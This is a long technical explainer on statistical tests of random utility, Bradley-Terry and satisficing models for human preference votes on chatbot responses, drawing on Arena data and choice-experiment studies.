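If a Block-Marschak polynomial is negative, no random utility model fits, because under such a model each polynomial equals a fraction of rankings, which can't be negative. Chang and colleagues credit Henry Block and Jacob Marschak with proving that random utility makes every polynomial non-negative, and Jean-Claude Falmagne with proving the converse, that some random utility model fits if every polynomial is non-negative.

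The drawback is that computing all the polynomials requires choice frequencies from every possible menu, while ordinary comparison data contain only pairs. The number of polynomials for n options is n × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 32 for four options and 5,120 for ten.

### Triangle inequalities

With pairs alone, the basic test of random utility is the triangle inequality: the probabilities that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X can sum to at most 2. In the fourth row of the table, X beats Y and Y beats Z 90% of the time each, so X must beat Z at least 80% of the time to satisfy the inequality. It does so only 55% of the time, which brings the sum to 2.25.

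Random utility allows the third row, a majority cycle at 60% each, because its sum is only 1.8. The fourth row breaks the limit without containing a majority cycle. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, note that weak stochastic transitivity and random utility on pairs don't imply each other. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* reanalyses two choice experiments and finds that 4 of the 26 subjects violated weak stochastic transitivity while fitting random utility.

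Song and colleagues report that, for up to five options, the triangle inequalities are the only restriction that random utility places on pairwise choices. Five options have ten triples, each with an upper and a lower limit, which makes 20 inequalities. Larger sets need further inequalities, and the number grows quickly. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, knew of no complete list for more than seven options, and the list for eight has at least 488,602,996 entries. An analyst with eight responses can still check the triangle inequalities. One clear violation is enough to reject random utility, but satisfying them all doesn't establish that it fits.

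If 20 inequalities are checked one at a time, sampling error can easily push one over its limit even if random utility is true. It is better to test them all together with a single test.

### Measuring the distance to random utility

Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, developed such a test. They wrote it for household spending, but it works for any finite collection of menus, including pairs. For X, Y and Z it goes as follows:

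1. Turn each ranking into a list of choices. Write 1 if X beats Y and 0 otherwise, then do the same for Y over Z and Z over X. The ranking X, Y, Z becomes (1, 1, 0). The six rankings give six of the eight corners of a cube. The two missing corners, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are the two possible cycles.
2. Take every mixture of these rankings. The mixtures fill a solid with flat faces, called a polytope. In this case it is the cube with two opposite corners sliced off, and the slices are the triangle inequality's limits of 2 and 1.
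3. Find the point in the polytope closest to the observed frequencies. The test statistic J is the squared distance to that point, multiplied by the total number of votes. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X 80% of the time each, with 100 votes on each pair. The closest point has all three at two-thirds, so J is 300 × 3 × (0.80 − 0.667)², or 16.
4. Work out how large J could be by chance. This uses a bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the votes, shifts them so that they represent a population that does fit random utility, and calculates J for each one. Reject random utility at the 5% level if the real J is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

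The last step needs care because the chance distribution of J depends on where the true frequencies lie, which the analyst doesn't know. If they lie deep inside the polytope, J is nearly always zero. If they lie on a face, about half of all samples fall outside the polytope, and more do if they lie near an edge where several faces meet.

Kitamura and Stoye deal with this by shrinking the polytope slightly, so that every ranking has a small minimum weight. They then simulate from the point in the shrunken polytope closest to the data. In effect, the test treats frequencies very near a face as if they were on it. With 100 votes on each of the three pairs, the minimum weight they suggest is 3.6%, and it shrinks as votes accumulate.

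A positive J counts as a rejection only if it is statistically significant. When Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to British spending data, the observed frequencies lay outside the polytope, but not significantly so.

For a long time the test was practical only for small problems, because even ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings. Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid listing them all by treating each ranking as a route through a network. Each route starts from the empty set and adds one option at a time, and the network for ten options has only 5,120 links. Chang and colleagues build on this idea and on the Block-Marschak polynomials, and cut the computing time for one dataset with 25 options from 57 hours to about 25 minutes.

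Chang and colleagues also found that testing more options together can give stronger evidence. In that dataset, the p-value was 0.14 with all 25 options but typically 0.42 in random subsets of 13, though neither is significant. They rejected random utility for choices made by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, but this is weak evidence about human raters.

Rejection by this test means that no fixed mixture of rankings produced the choices. This may be because different kinds of raters saw different pairs, rather than because of how raters choose.

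### Bayesian model selection

A conventional test may fail to reject random utility because the model is right or because there are too few votes. Bayes factors are meant to distinguish these cases. Song and colleagues compare a model whose pairwise probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequalities with one that allows any probabilities. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the first model divided by their probability under the second. Song and colleagues count a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for random utility, a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything between as inconclusive.

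A convenient way to calculate the Bayes factor is to start with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities and update it on the votes. The Bayes factor is then the share of the posterior that satisfies the inequalities, divided by the share of the prior that does.

With three responses, two-thirds of the prior satisfies the inequalities, so the Bayes factor in favour of random utility can't exceed 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5, however many votes there are. The majority cycle at 60%, with 100 votes on each pair, gives roughly this maximum, which is still inconclusive. Under these cut-offs, a test with three responses can refute random utility but can't substantially support it. Larger sets allow stronger support because the inequalities rule out more of the prior.

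The cut-offs are also fairly lenient about what counts as evidence against random utility. Suppose each option in the cycle beats the next in 70% of votes, again with 100 votes on each pair. The three probabilities sum to 2.1 and the Bayes factor is about 0.2, which counts as substantial evidence against random utility, but a conventional one-sided test of whether the sum exceeds 2 gives a p-value of about 0.1.

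### How many votes, and what kind

Seshadri and Ugander give a lower bound on the number of votes that any test of independence of irrelevant alternatives needs. The bound depends on the number of options n and on δ, the distance between the true choice frequencies and the nearest ones that satisfy the condition. If the data consist of all pairs, the bound grows in proportion to n/δ². If the test has to cover menus of every size, the bound grows exponentially, roughly doubling with every two options added.

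These results are about the worst case, in which the departure could be anywhere and take any form. It therefore makes sense to test for a specific departure, as with the multiplier k, though such a test may miss others completely.

Other limits don't go away with more votes. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study random utility models with normally distributed errors that may be correlated between options. They prove that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities. In the simplest case, all the average utilities are equal, so every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations are.

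The two copies and Y get the same pairwise votes as three unrelated responses of equal quality, so no amount of pairwise data could reveal that a single scale fails on the menu of all three. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that asking raters for the best of three is enough to recover the correlations. This is a strong reason to include some menus of three in a rating task.

The same problem limits what one can learn from a departure that does show up in the pairwise data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* shows that if errors are normal and votes between related models have a multiplier of k, then k² equals (1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between related models' errors and ρ₀ is the correlation between unrelated models' errors. The votes determine this ratio but not either correlation. For example, a multiplier of 1.5 implies a ρ of 0.56 if ρ₀ is 0 and 0.69 if ρ₀ is 0.3.

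### Prompts that appear only once

All the tests above start from choice frequencies. According to Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, the main assumption of choice modelling is that utility depends on how often a person chooses one item over another "in repeated choices". Reward-model data rarely contain these. Most training prompts appear once, with one pair of responses and one vote, so the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. There are no cycles either, because neither response is compared with a third. If each response has its own score, Bradley-Terry fits these data perfectly, and so does almost any other theory. Even HelpSteer2-Preference has only three to five judgements per pair, far fewer than the hundreds needed to test the product rule above.

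Analysts therefore have to pool votes from different prompts. One way is to pool by model, treating each language model as an option and counting how often its responses win. The pooled votes can fail to fit a single scale even when the votes on each prompt fit one. Suppose that models X, Y and Z have scores of 6, 3 and 0 on 60% of prompts, and 0, 3 and 6 on the rest, and that the votes on each prompt fit Bradley-Terry exactly. Over all prompts, X beats Y 59% of the time, Y beats Z 59% of the time, and X beats Z 60% of the time, while the product rule requires 68%. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* therefore treats the failure of a single scale within prompts as a hypothesis, because votes pooled by model don't establish it.

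Pooling votes across prompts is less of a problem for testing random utility. If random utility holds for every prompt, and every pair of models faces the same mix of prompts, it also holds for the pooled votes, because combining mixtures of rankings gives another mixture of rankings. A violation in the pooled votes would then mean that random utility fails on at least some prompts. This doesn't follow if the mix differs between pairs. If raters compared X with Y only on maths, Y with Z only on poetry, and Z with X only on code, X could always beat Y, Y always beat Z, and Z always beat X. Those three probabilities would sum to 3 even if random utility held on every prompt. The mix of raters must also be the same for every pair, since people with different tastes may end up judging different pairs.

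Pooling can also hide violations. If raters' choices cycle in one direction on half the prompts and in the opposite direction on the other half, the pooled choices split 50-50 for every pair, and a single scale fits them perfectly.

The other way is to pool by features, as reward models already do. The network learns which traits raters favour across many prompts and uses them to score responses that nobody has compared. An analyst can then hold out some comparisons, group them by predicted score gap, and check whether raters choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is 1. But this tests the network and the Bradley-Terry formula together, so an overconfident network could fail even if raters do have a single scale. A good match isn't conclusive either, because raters may choose the higher-scoring response more often than predicted in some pairs and less often in others,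 and the errors may cancel out.

The direct solution is to choose a few prompts, write several responses to each, and have many raters compare every pair of responses to the same prompt. Detecting a departure as large as the one in the table's second row takes 600 votes per pair, or 1,800 votes for one prompt with three responses. Collecting that many votes per prompt would be expensive for a training set but not for an experiment.

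## What have these tests found in comparisons of chatbot responses?

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports the largest test of whether human votes fit a single scale. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Votes between related models are more one-sided than these scores predict. For example, based on their results against other models, Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B, a smaller model of the same generation, in 60.3% of their contests. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 contests in which voters picked a winner.

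### Votes between related models

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* sorts the pairs of models into four groups by lineage before using any votes: versions of one model (such as two dated releases of GPT-4), different sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. The analysis drops ties and any pair with fewer than 50 decisive votes, which leaves 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. It then fits all the scores and the multipliers k together by maximum likelihood, with k fixed at 1 for unrelated models.

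| Kind of pair | Pairs in 2024 | k, 2024 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes | k, 2024, ties as a third outcome | k, 2024, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| Sizes | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.06 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. The intervals come from resampling whole families of models, and the version multiplier stays between 1.34 and 1.43 when any one family is left out.

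The likelihood-ratio test rejects Bradley-Terry, with a statistic of 177.6 on three degrees of freedom against a 5% threshold of 7.8. That calculation assumes independent votes, but the real votes vary 1.71 times as much as independent ones would. Dividing the statistic by 1.71 to correct for this gives 104, and the p-value is still below 10⁻²¹. The check that needs no fitted scores also shows a departure from Bradley-Terry, under which the slope of direct on indirect log-odds would be 1. The slope is 0.99 for unrelated models, but 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for sizes of the same model and 1.10 for models from one lab.

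The 2025 column comes from a later release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Its three multipliers jointly differ significantly from 1, with a statistic of 13.3, or 11.8 after the correction for overdispersion (p = 0.008). The individual estimates are imprecise. For example, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37 with the same 50-vote minimum as in 2024. The newer votes therefore support the effect but give only a rough estimate of its size for each kind of pair.

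The size of the version effect depends on how ties are treated, but its multiplier stays above 1 in every case. Related models tie more often, with ties making up 44% of votes between versions and 35% between unrelated models. Treating a tie as a third outcome with its own probability separates how often models tie from how decisive the remaining votes are. This lowers the version multiplier from 1.37 to 1.21 and barely changes the other two. Counting only plain ties, which presumably leaves out votes that both responses are bad, gives 1.43 for versions. Treating each tie as half a win for each side pulls every pair towards 50-50, but all three multipliers stay above 1.

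Giving each model a separate score for every week hardly changes the results (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13). This check matters because Arena shows a new model often in its first weeks, frequently against its predecessor, and voters and models may change later. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99, so launching together doesn't seem to produce the effect.

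The correction barely changes Arena's leaderboard. Models move by an average of 2.2 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, and the largest move is 8 points. No two versions or sizes of the same model swap places. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores.

The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* estimates by simulation that about 260 direct votes are enough to measure this win rate to within 3 percentage points. If the lab instead uses plain scores to infer the win rate from votes against other opponents, an error of about 2.5 points remains however many votes it collects, because plain scores convert those votes into the wrong odds. It is unclear how well the multipliers carry over to new models. When the analysis applied the 2024 multipliers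 unchanged to the 2025 models, it couldn't establish that they predicted winners better than plain scores did.

### Correlated utilities

These results are evidence against giving each model a single score, but not against random utility, because correlated errors would produce the same pattern. Suppose a visitor dislikes long bulleted lists. If two versions of a model both write them, the dislike lowers the utility of both responses and cancels out in the comparison, so the visitor's choice depends more on whatever makes one version better. If one version is instead compared with an unrelated model that writes plain paragraphs, the dislike doesn't cancel, and it adds noise to the comparison of quality.

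Bradley-Terry cannot account for this because it assumes independent errors. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, knowing that a user likes one response doesn't help predict which others they will like. If errors are normal and only those of related models are correlated, the multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 imply correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. If unrelated models' errors also have a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible for models that share training data, the correlations between related models rise to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

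A more direct argument for keeping random utility is that the model with multipliers, which beats Bradley-Terry on these votes, is itself a random utility model. It is a nested logit, a standard model that groups similar options into nests. Here each lab is a nest that contains generations, and each generation contains lines of versions. A nested logit is a random utility model as long as the multipliers are at least 1 and don't fall as the relationship gets closer, and the 2024 estimates meet both conditions.

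If shared habits cancel, decisiveness should depend on how alike the responses are. In the 2025 votes, an increase of one standard deviation in the similarity of two models' wording raises k by 12%, and lineage adds almost no predictive power once the analysis includes wording. In the 2024 votes, formatting predicts decisiveness better than wording does, and lineage adds some predictive power to either. In both years, similarity of meaning is a weaker predictor than surface similarity. These results fit the idea that shared quirks of style cancel, but similar models also tend to be strong on the same prompts, and the analysis doesn't separate the two explanations.

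Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, had already applied correlated utilities to Arena votes. In their model each competitor's score varies around a mean, and the log-odds of i over j are

(μᵢ − μⱼ) / √sᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ = σᵢᵢ + σⱼⱼ − 2σᵢⱼ.

Here μ is a mean score, σᵢᵢ and σⱼⱼ are variances, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two scores. A high covariance makes s small, so the same gap in means produces more one-sided votes. Ameli and colleagues estimated the covariances from the votes alone, without using lineage. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* refitted this model and found that it predicted held-out votes hardly better than plain scores did, and was worse than plain scores on pairs left out of the fitting data. This is unsurprising because pairwise votes can't identify the correlations without outside information. But even the multipliers,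 which use outside information, improve the average prediction by only about 0.1%, and most of that gain comes from predicting ties.

The multipliers also provide little evidence about satisficing. Suppose a new version gives an acceptable response to 80% of prompts and the old version to 70%, and raters who find both acceptable choose whichever they read first, with the order random. Prompts where only one version is acceptable then contribute 10 percentage points to the new version's lead, however much the two versions' failures overlap. Any extra decisiveness between near-copies has to come from prompts where both fail, and on those a satisficer reads both responses and picks the better one, as a maximiser would.

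### Cycles in Arena votes

A single scale can fail for other reasons. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers raters with limited attention and models their choices as

log-odds of A over B = η + β × (reward of A − reward of B).

The reward is how good the rater would judge a response to be after careful thought. The multiplier β is higher when the rater pays more attention to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first response. If β is close to zero, even a large difference in reward produces votes close to 50-50. The two responses would then get similar Bradley-Terry scores, even if one contained a serious error that most raters missed.

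If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, a single scale still fits, because β only stretches it. If β varies, the scores can put responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is better than B, which is better than C. For one choice of values, 60% of raters choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, so the majority is right about every pair. But with 100 votes on each pair, B gets 128 wins and A gets 120. Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by total wins when every pair has the same number of votes, so B gets the highest score.

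This example is compatible with random utility because the probabilities around the cycle sum to 1.88, below the limit of 2. Uneven attention can also produce choices that are incompatible with it. If 95% chose A over B, 95% chose B over C and only 51% chose A over C, the sum would be 2.39.

Xing looked for cycles in an earlier Arena release. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, with 43 independent cycles. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that differences in scores can reproduce and a leftover cyclic part, which made up 4.2% of the total weighted sum of squares. Some of that is sampling noise, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% across the simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them. Counting ties as half wins weakens the result to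 p = 0.06.

The misfit is small. The best single scale loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. For comparison, the result of an even contest carries one bit. For evenly matched models, these losses are equivalent to errors of about 2 to 3 percentage points in predicted win rates.

The evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests, because the simulations assume independent votes. Xing's likelihood-ratio statistic is 70.6 for the 43 cycles. If these votes were as overdispersed as those in the larger Arena log, dividing by 1.71 to correct for this would reduce the statistic to 41, about the value expected by chance. This correction is probably too severe, since a failure of the single scale also makes votes look overdispersed. But a test for any departure from a single scale can't distinguish such a failure from dependence between votes. The test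 on related models is more reliable because it checks for a specific departure in pairs chosen beforehand.

Neither analysis tests the triangle inequality, but Xing's figures suggest that Arena votes satisfy it by a wide margin. The largest log-odds in the sample are about 1.8, which is an 86% win rate. If Bradley-Terry held for three models within that range, the probabilities around the cycle would sum to at most 1.56. The sum would have to exceed 2 to violate the inequality, which would require the three win rates to depart from Bradley-Terry by about 15 percentage points each. A few triangles could be extreme even with an average misfit of 2 or 3 points, but Xing found no individual cycle that stood out after accounting for the number of cycles.

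### Are near-copies harder to compare, or easier?

Xing's β and the multiplier k play the same role, but the expectations about near-copies that accompany them are opposite. If subtle differences are hard to notice, votes between near-copies should be closer to 50-50 than their scores imply. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* finds that they are further from 50-50, and treats this as evidence against attention as the explanation.

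One reply is that voters who can't see a difference may vote for a tie, and the main analysis drops ties. Related models often tie, which is consistent with this. But the multipliers stay above 1 even when ties count as half wins, so this kind of inattention isn't strong enough to reverse the effect.

A better reply is that near-copies may be *easier* to compare, because the few differences stand out when two responses share most of their wording. The 2025 votes fit this idea, since voters are less decisive when the two models' responses differ a lot in length. Xing's equation is also compatible with it, because the equation doesn't specify which pairs have a low β.

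However, Xing proves that the equation can reproduce any set of pairwise choice probabilities, whatever rewards one assumes, if the defaults are chosen suitably. The Arena votes therefore count against the prediction that similar responses get less decisive votes, but they don't test the general idea of limited attention.

Response times might help to test it. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer, while their response times contained information about the size of the gap. Timing people as they compare chatbot responses could help to distinguish pairs that are equally good from pairs whose difference is hard to see.

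### Near-copies in larger menus

Arena shows two responses at a time, so its votes can't test independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that human preferences for text must violate this condition because almost any response has near-duplicates that would split its votes.

They are mainly concerned with how this affects training. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one type of response, 40% prefer another, and all are indifferent between responses of the type they prefer. If they choose from two responses of the majority's type and one of the minority's, the majority's votes split evenly, giving each of its responses 30%, and the minority's response wins with 40%. A reward model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives then scores the minority's response higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29, and training steers the language model towards the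 type that most raters don't want. With one response of each type, the majority's response correctly scores higher.

The problem gets worse if the language model already writes mostly what the majority likes, because menus then contain more duplicates of that type. Xu and colleagues derive when training will favour the minority's type instead. If 80% of the model's responses are of the majority's type and each menu contains four responses, this happens unless at least 66% of raters are in the majority. With menus of two, a bare majority is enough to prevent this.

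None of this evidence comes from human raters. Besides the constructed examples, Xu and colleagues ran an experiment in which GPT-4 simulated the raters. The only prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones, and the simulated raters preferred an informative answer 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of responses picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. A second one, trained on menus with three GPT-4 responses and one from GPT-3.5, did worse than chance. The experiment shows that the training failure can happen when raters behave as assumed, but it doesn't show that human raters behave that way.

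Even if they do, that would rule out only a single utility scale, because each rater in the constructed examples still maximises a utility. These raters pick at random among equally good responses, which would also fit satisficing.

The closest thing to a human test uses PRISM, the source of the example about South Africa's president. Its participants wrote a prompt, saw up to four responses on one screen and rated each from 1 to 100. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* treats the highest-rated response as the participant's choice, which gives 7,990 menus from 1,396 people. It tests independence of irrelevant alternatives by checking whether the odds of choosing an outsider over a given model are higher when a relative of that model is also on the menu.

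| Relative on the menu | Shift in log-odds towards the outsider | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Another version | +0.17 | −0.06 to 0.39 |
| Another size | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.11 |
| Same lab | +0.04 | −0.09 to 0.16 |

None of these shifts is clearly different from zero. The dataset contains only two pairs of versions. For one of them, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, the shift is +0.40 (0.08 to 0.69), which multiplies the odds of the outsider by about 1.5. This is some evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives in human choices, but it comes from a single pair of models.

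The ratings themselves give clearer support for correlated utilities. After adjusting for each model's average and spread, the correlation between two versions' ratings on the same menu is 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. If ratings were normally distributed with the observed correlations, adding another version should shift the log-odds by about +0.20. The actual shift is +0.22, excluding menus with a tie for first place. PRISM may therefore be too small to detect an effect of the expected size.

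### From models to single responses

A reward model scores one response to one prompt, but an Arena score pools many prompts, and pooling alone could produce the multipliers. Suppose one model's responses score 0.5 higher than another's on average. If the gap is 0.5 on every prompt, the better model wins 62% of votes. If the gap is 2.5 on half the prompts and −1.5 on the rest, it wins only 55%. Versions of one model probably resemble the first case, because they tend to be good at the same things, while unrelated models probably resemble the second. Votes between versions would then look more decisive than votes between unrelated models, even if Bradley-Terry held on every prompt.

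*Similar Models, Broken Odds* checks this by sorting prompts into 20 topics and giving each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers go up instead of disappearing. But prompts within a topic still differ a lot, and a finer check isn't possible because Arena's prompts usually get one vote each.

In one experiment, four language models judged responses to 200 Arena prompts, choosing among two or three responses at a time, 138,400 times in all. When all prompts were pooled, replacing an unrelated response with a near-copy of one of the others shifted the log-odds by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) towards the response that had no near-copy, as correlated utilities would predict. When choices were compared only within the same prompt, the shift fell to 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) and was clearly positive for only two of the four judges. Differences between prompts therefore seem to explain much of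 the pooled effect, at least for these judges.

For human raters, the most relevant data are 177,467 comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, which OpenAI researchers collected in 2020 to train reward models. Many of the comparisons are between two summaries from the same model, as is common in reward-model training. The analysis gives each summary its own quality, so it doesn't pool posts the way Arena scores pool prompts. Two summaries from one model have a multiplier of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), similar to the Arena result, but the multiplier falls to 1.02 in the training data alone. Among summaries written by models, more similar pairs get *less* decisive votes, the opposite of the Arena pattern. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* calls the test inconclusive, so it remains unclear whether one score per response fits human choices on a single prompt.

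## Is there evidence that people, and raters in particular, stop at good enough?

The best evidence that people satisfice comes from laboratory tasks unrelated to chatbots. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin asked students at New York University to choose among amounts of money, each written in words as a series of additions and subtractions. The students received the amount they chose in two randomly drawn rounds, so the best option was the largest, but finding it took work. In an ordinary version of the task with no time limit, they missed the largest amount in almost 38% of rounds and gave up 17% of the money available. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time.

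These failures alone don't show that the students stopped early, because they may have read everything and miscalculated.

### Recording provisional choices

To see how people search, Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 students and 1,066 rounds. In each round, students could select any option and change their selection as often as they liked for up to two minutes. The computer paid them for the option they had selected at a random moment. They learned which moment counted only when the round ended, so it made sense to always keep the best option found so far selected. The resulting record of provisional choices is called choice process data.

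If people satisfice, this record should show two patterns. First, if they evaluate options one at a time, each new selection should be worth more than the last. It usually was, and 68 of the 76 students fitted this pattern better than 95% of simulated students who switched at random. Second, people should keep searching while their selection is below some threshold and stop once it is above. Caplin and colleagues used data from those 68 students to estimate one threshold for each type of menu, then counted how many decisions to stop or continue agreed with it.

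| Options in menu | Threshold, 3 operations | Decisions that fit | Threshold, 7 operations | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | 90% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | $11.18 | 87% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | $15.54 | 82% | $10.84 | 78% |

Overall, thresholds account for about 86% of decisions with simple options and 78% with complex ones, compared with 50% if people stopped at random. The timing of selections also fits thresholds, since students who found a large amount straight away finished quickly and those who switched most often took longest. This pattern is hard to explain if people search for a fixed time.

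When a student selects the largest amount and then submits it, we can't tell whether they kept looking before submitting. Caplin and colleagues therefore counted a student as having stopped only if a larger amount was still on the menu, so their estimates leave out the final decision in every round where the student found the best option.

They also tested the rival explanation, that students read every option but made errors. Their error model adds an independent Gumbel error to the value of each option, as Bradley-Terry does for pairs. The errors must be very large to fit the choices. In the hardest menus, their standard deviation is $7.25, while the average option is worth about $4. Even with errors this large, simulated students miss the best option 44% of the time, while real students missed it 81% of the time. The error model also predicts more switches to smaller amounts than students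 made, for every type of menu.

This is strong evidence for satisficing over one particular utility model in this task. It isn't evidence against random utility in general, since a satisficer with a fixed threshold and a fixed distribution of search orders is also a random utility maximiser. Much of the evidence comes from the provisional choices, which ordinary comparison data don't include.

### Why thresholds move

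Stopping at a threshold can be the best strategy when looking is costly. Caplin and colleagues show that in the ordinary version of the task, the optimal threshold r is the one at which the expected gain from evaluating another option equals the cost of doing so. The amounts followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, so, ignoring a cap at $35, the expected gain is

4 × exp(−r/4) dollars.

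Harder arithmetic makes each option take more effort to evaluate, which should lower the threshold, and it did. The formula doesn't include the size of the menu, so that shouldn't affect the threshold. But in the ordinary version, the estimated thresholds for simple options were $10.05 with ten options and $16.38 with 40. For these to be optimal for someone who cared only about expected money, evaluating another option would have to cost about 32 cents with ten options and 7 cents with 40, even though the arithmetic was equally hard. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may instead follow a rule of thumb from everyday life, where they also learn more about what is available by searching a larger menu.

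Both trends suggest that raters might have low thresholds, because chatbot responses take effort to evaluate and usually come in pairs. But a pair is much smaller than a menu of ten, and skipping one response saves much less work than skipping 30. How often options reach the threshold also matters. Only about one amount in eleven was worth $9.54 or more, so a student who applied that threshold to a menu of two would nearly always evaluate both. By contrast, a rater comparing two recent language models on an easy question may find that almost every response is good enough.

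Students also varied in their search order. About half (53%) searched mostly from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In a further experiment that mixed simple and complex options in one menu, students also tended to start with the simple ones. Raters might similarly read the shorter response first, and an analyst who assumes that everyone starts on the left would then get the search order wrong.

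### Lotteries that take effort to understand

Everyone should agree on the best option in the arithmetic task, but Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, studied choices on which people can reasonably differ. They recruited 2,135 people online, who made 12,297 choices among five lotteries and a default of 12 tokens for certain. The default came first on the screen and was already selected. Participants had to do arithmetic to work out each lottery's prizes, and each person chose from the same menu at three levels of difficulty, from hardest to easiest. Together, participants saw every possible menu, which a full test of random utility requires.

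People kept the default more often when the arithmetic was harder. The lotteries on the menu stayed the same, so people's preferences shouldn't have changed, which suggests that some of them didn't work out what the lotteries were worth. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that up to 24% of people at the hardest level, 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest chose a worse option because they didn't consider all the options.

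Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues tested random utility with Kitamura and Stoye's method. When they tested each difficulty level separately, they couldn't reject it at 5% significance (p = 0.90 for the hardest, 0.09 for the middle and 0.53 for the easiest). They did reject it when they pooled the three levels, and they rejected the hypothesis that one distribution of rankings explains all three (p < 0.002). The published version, *Random utility and limited consideration* (2023), concludes that random utility can't explain the population's choices.

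The surviving model, logit attention, assigns an attention weight to every possible set of options. A person notices one of the sets that the menu allows, with probability proportional to its weight, and then takes the best option in it. If they notice nothing, they keep the default. Suppose that noticing nothing and noticing only lottery X each have a weight of 1. When X is the only lottery on offer, people choose it half the time. Suppose a worse lottery, Y, is then added, and noticing only Y has a weight of 1 while noticing both has a weight of 3, perhaps because the two are easy to compare. People now choose X with probability (1 + 3)/6, or 67%. Adding Y has raised X's share, which violates regularity.

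Aguiar and colleagues note that people chose the first lottery after the default more often than later ones, especially when the arithmetic was hard. We would expect this if some people stopped early, but they didn't test satisficing and left order effects to future work.

Their rejections of random utility are also compatible with some kinds of satisficing. If people lower their thresholds when the arithmetic gets harder, as the students did, their choices would fit a different distribution of rankings at each level of difficulty. They would then fail the test for a single distribution, even if they fitted random utility at every level.

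The pooled rejection is harder to explain this way. Each person faced all three levels, so every menu had roughly the same mix of levels. A mixture of random utility models is itself a random utility model. The lotteries appeared in random order, so people who read down the screen with a fixed threshold would also fit a random utility model. However, people whose thresholds rise with the size of the menu, as the students' did, can violate regularity. The pooled result is somewhat less secure than it looks, because each person made three choices from the same menu, which are unlikely to be independent.

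Most reward-model data has only two responses per menu, so thresholds that depend on menu size can't produce such violations there. Even if raters behave just like the people in these experiments, researchers would need menus of different sizes to see it.

### Fitting a threshold to final choices

Most datasets record only what people finally chose. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022) developed a model for such data in *A simple satisficing model*. In their model, a person looks at the options in a known order and finds an option with utility v acceptable with probability σ(v − τ), where τ is the threshold. The person takes the first acceptable option. If there is none, the person falls back on another rule, such as an ordinary logit choice among all the options.

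A person with a very low threshold always takes the first option, and one with a very high threshold always uses the fallback, which for two responses is Bradley-Terry. An analyst can therefore fit Bradley-Terry and the threshold model to the same comparisons and check whether the threshold improves the fit.

For pairs of responses, the model gives a simple prediction about position. Let a and b be the probabilities that a rater finds A and B acceptable, and let q be the probability that the rater starts on the left. When A is on the left,

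P(A wins) = a(1 − b) + qab + (1 − a)(1 − b) × σ(r(A) − r(B)).

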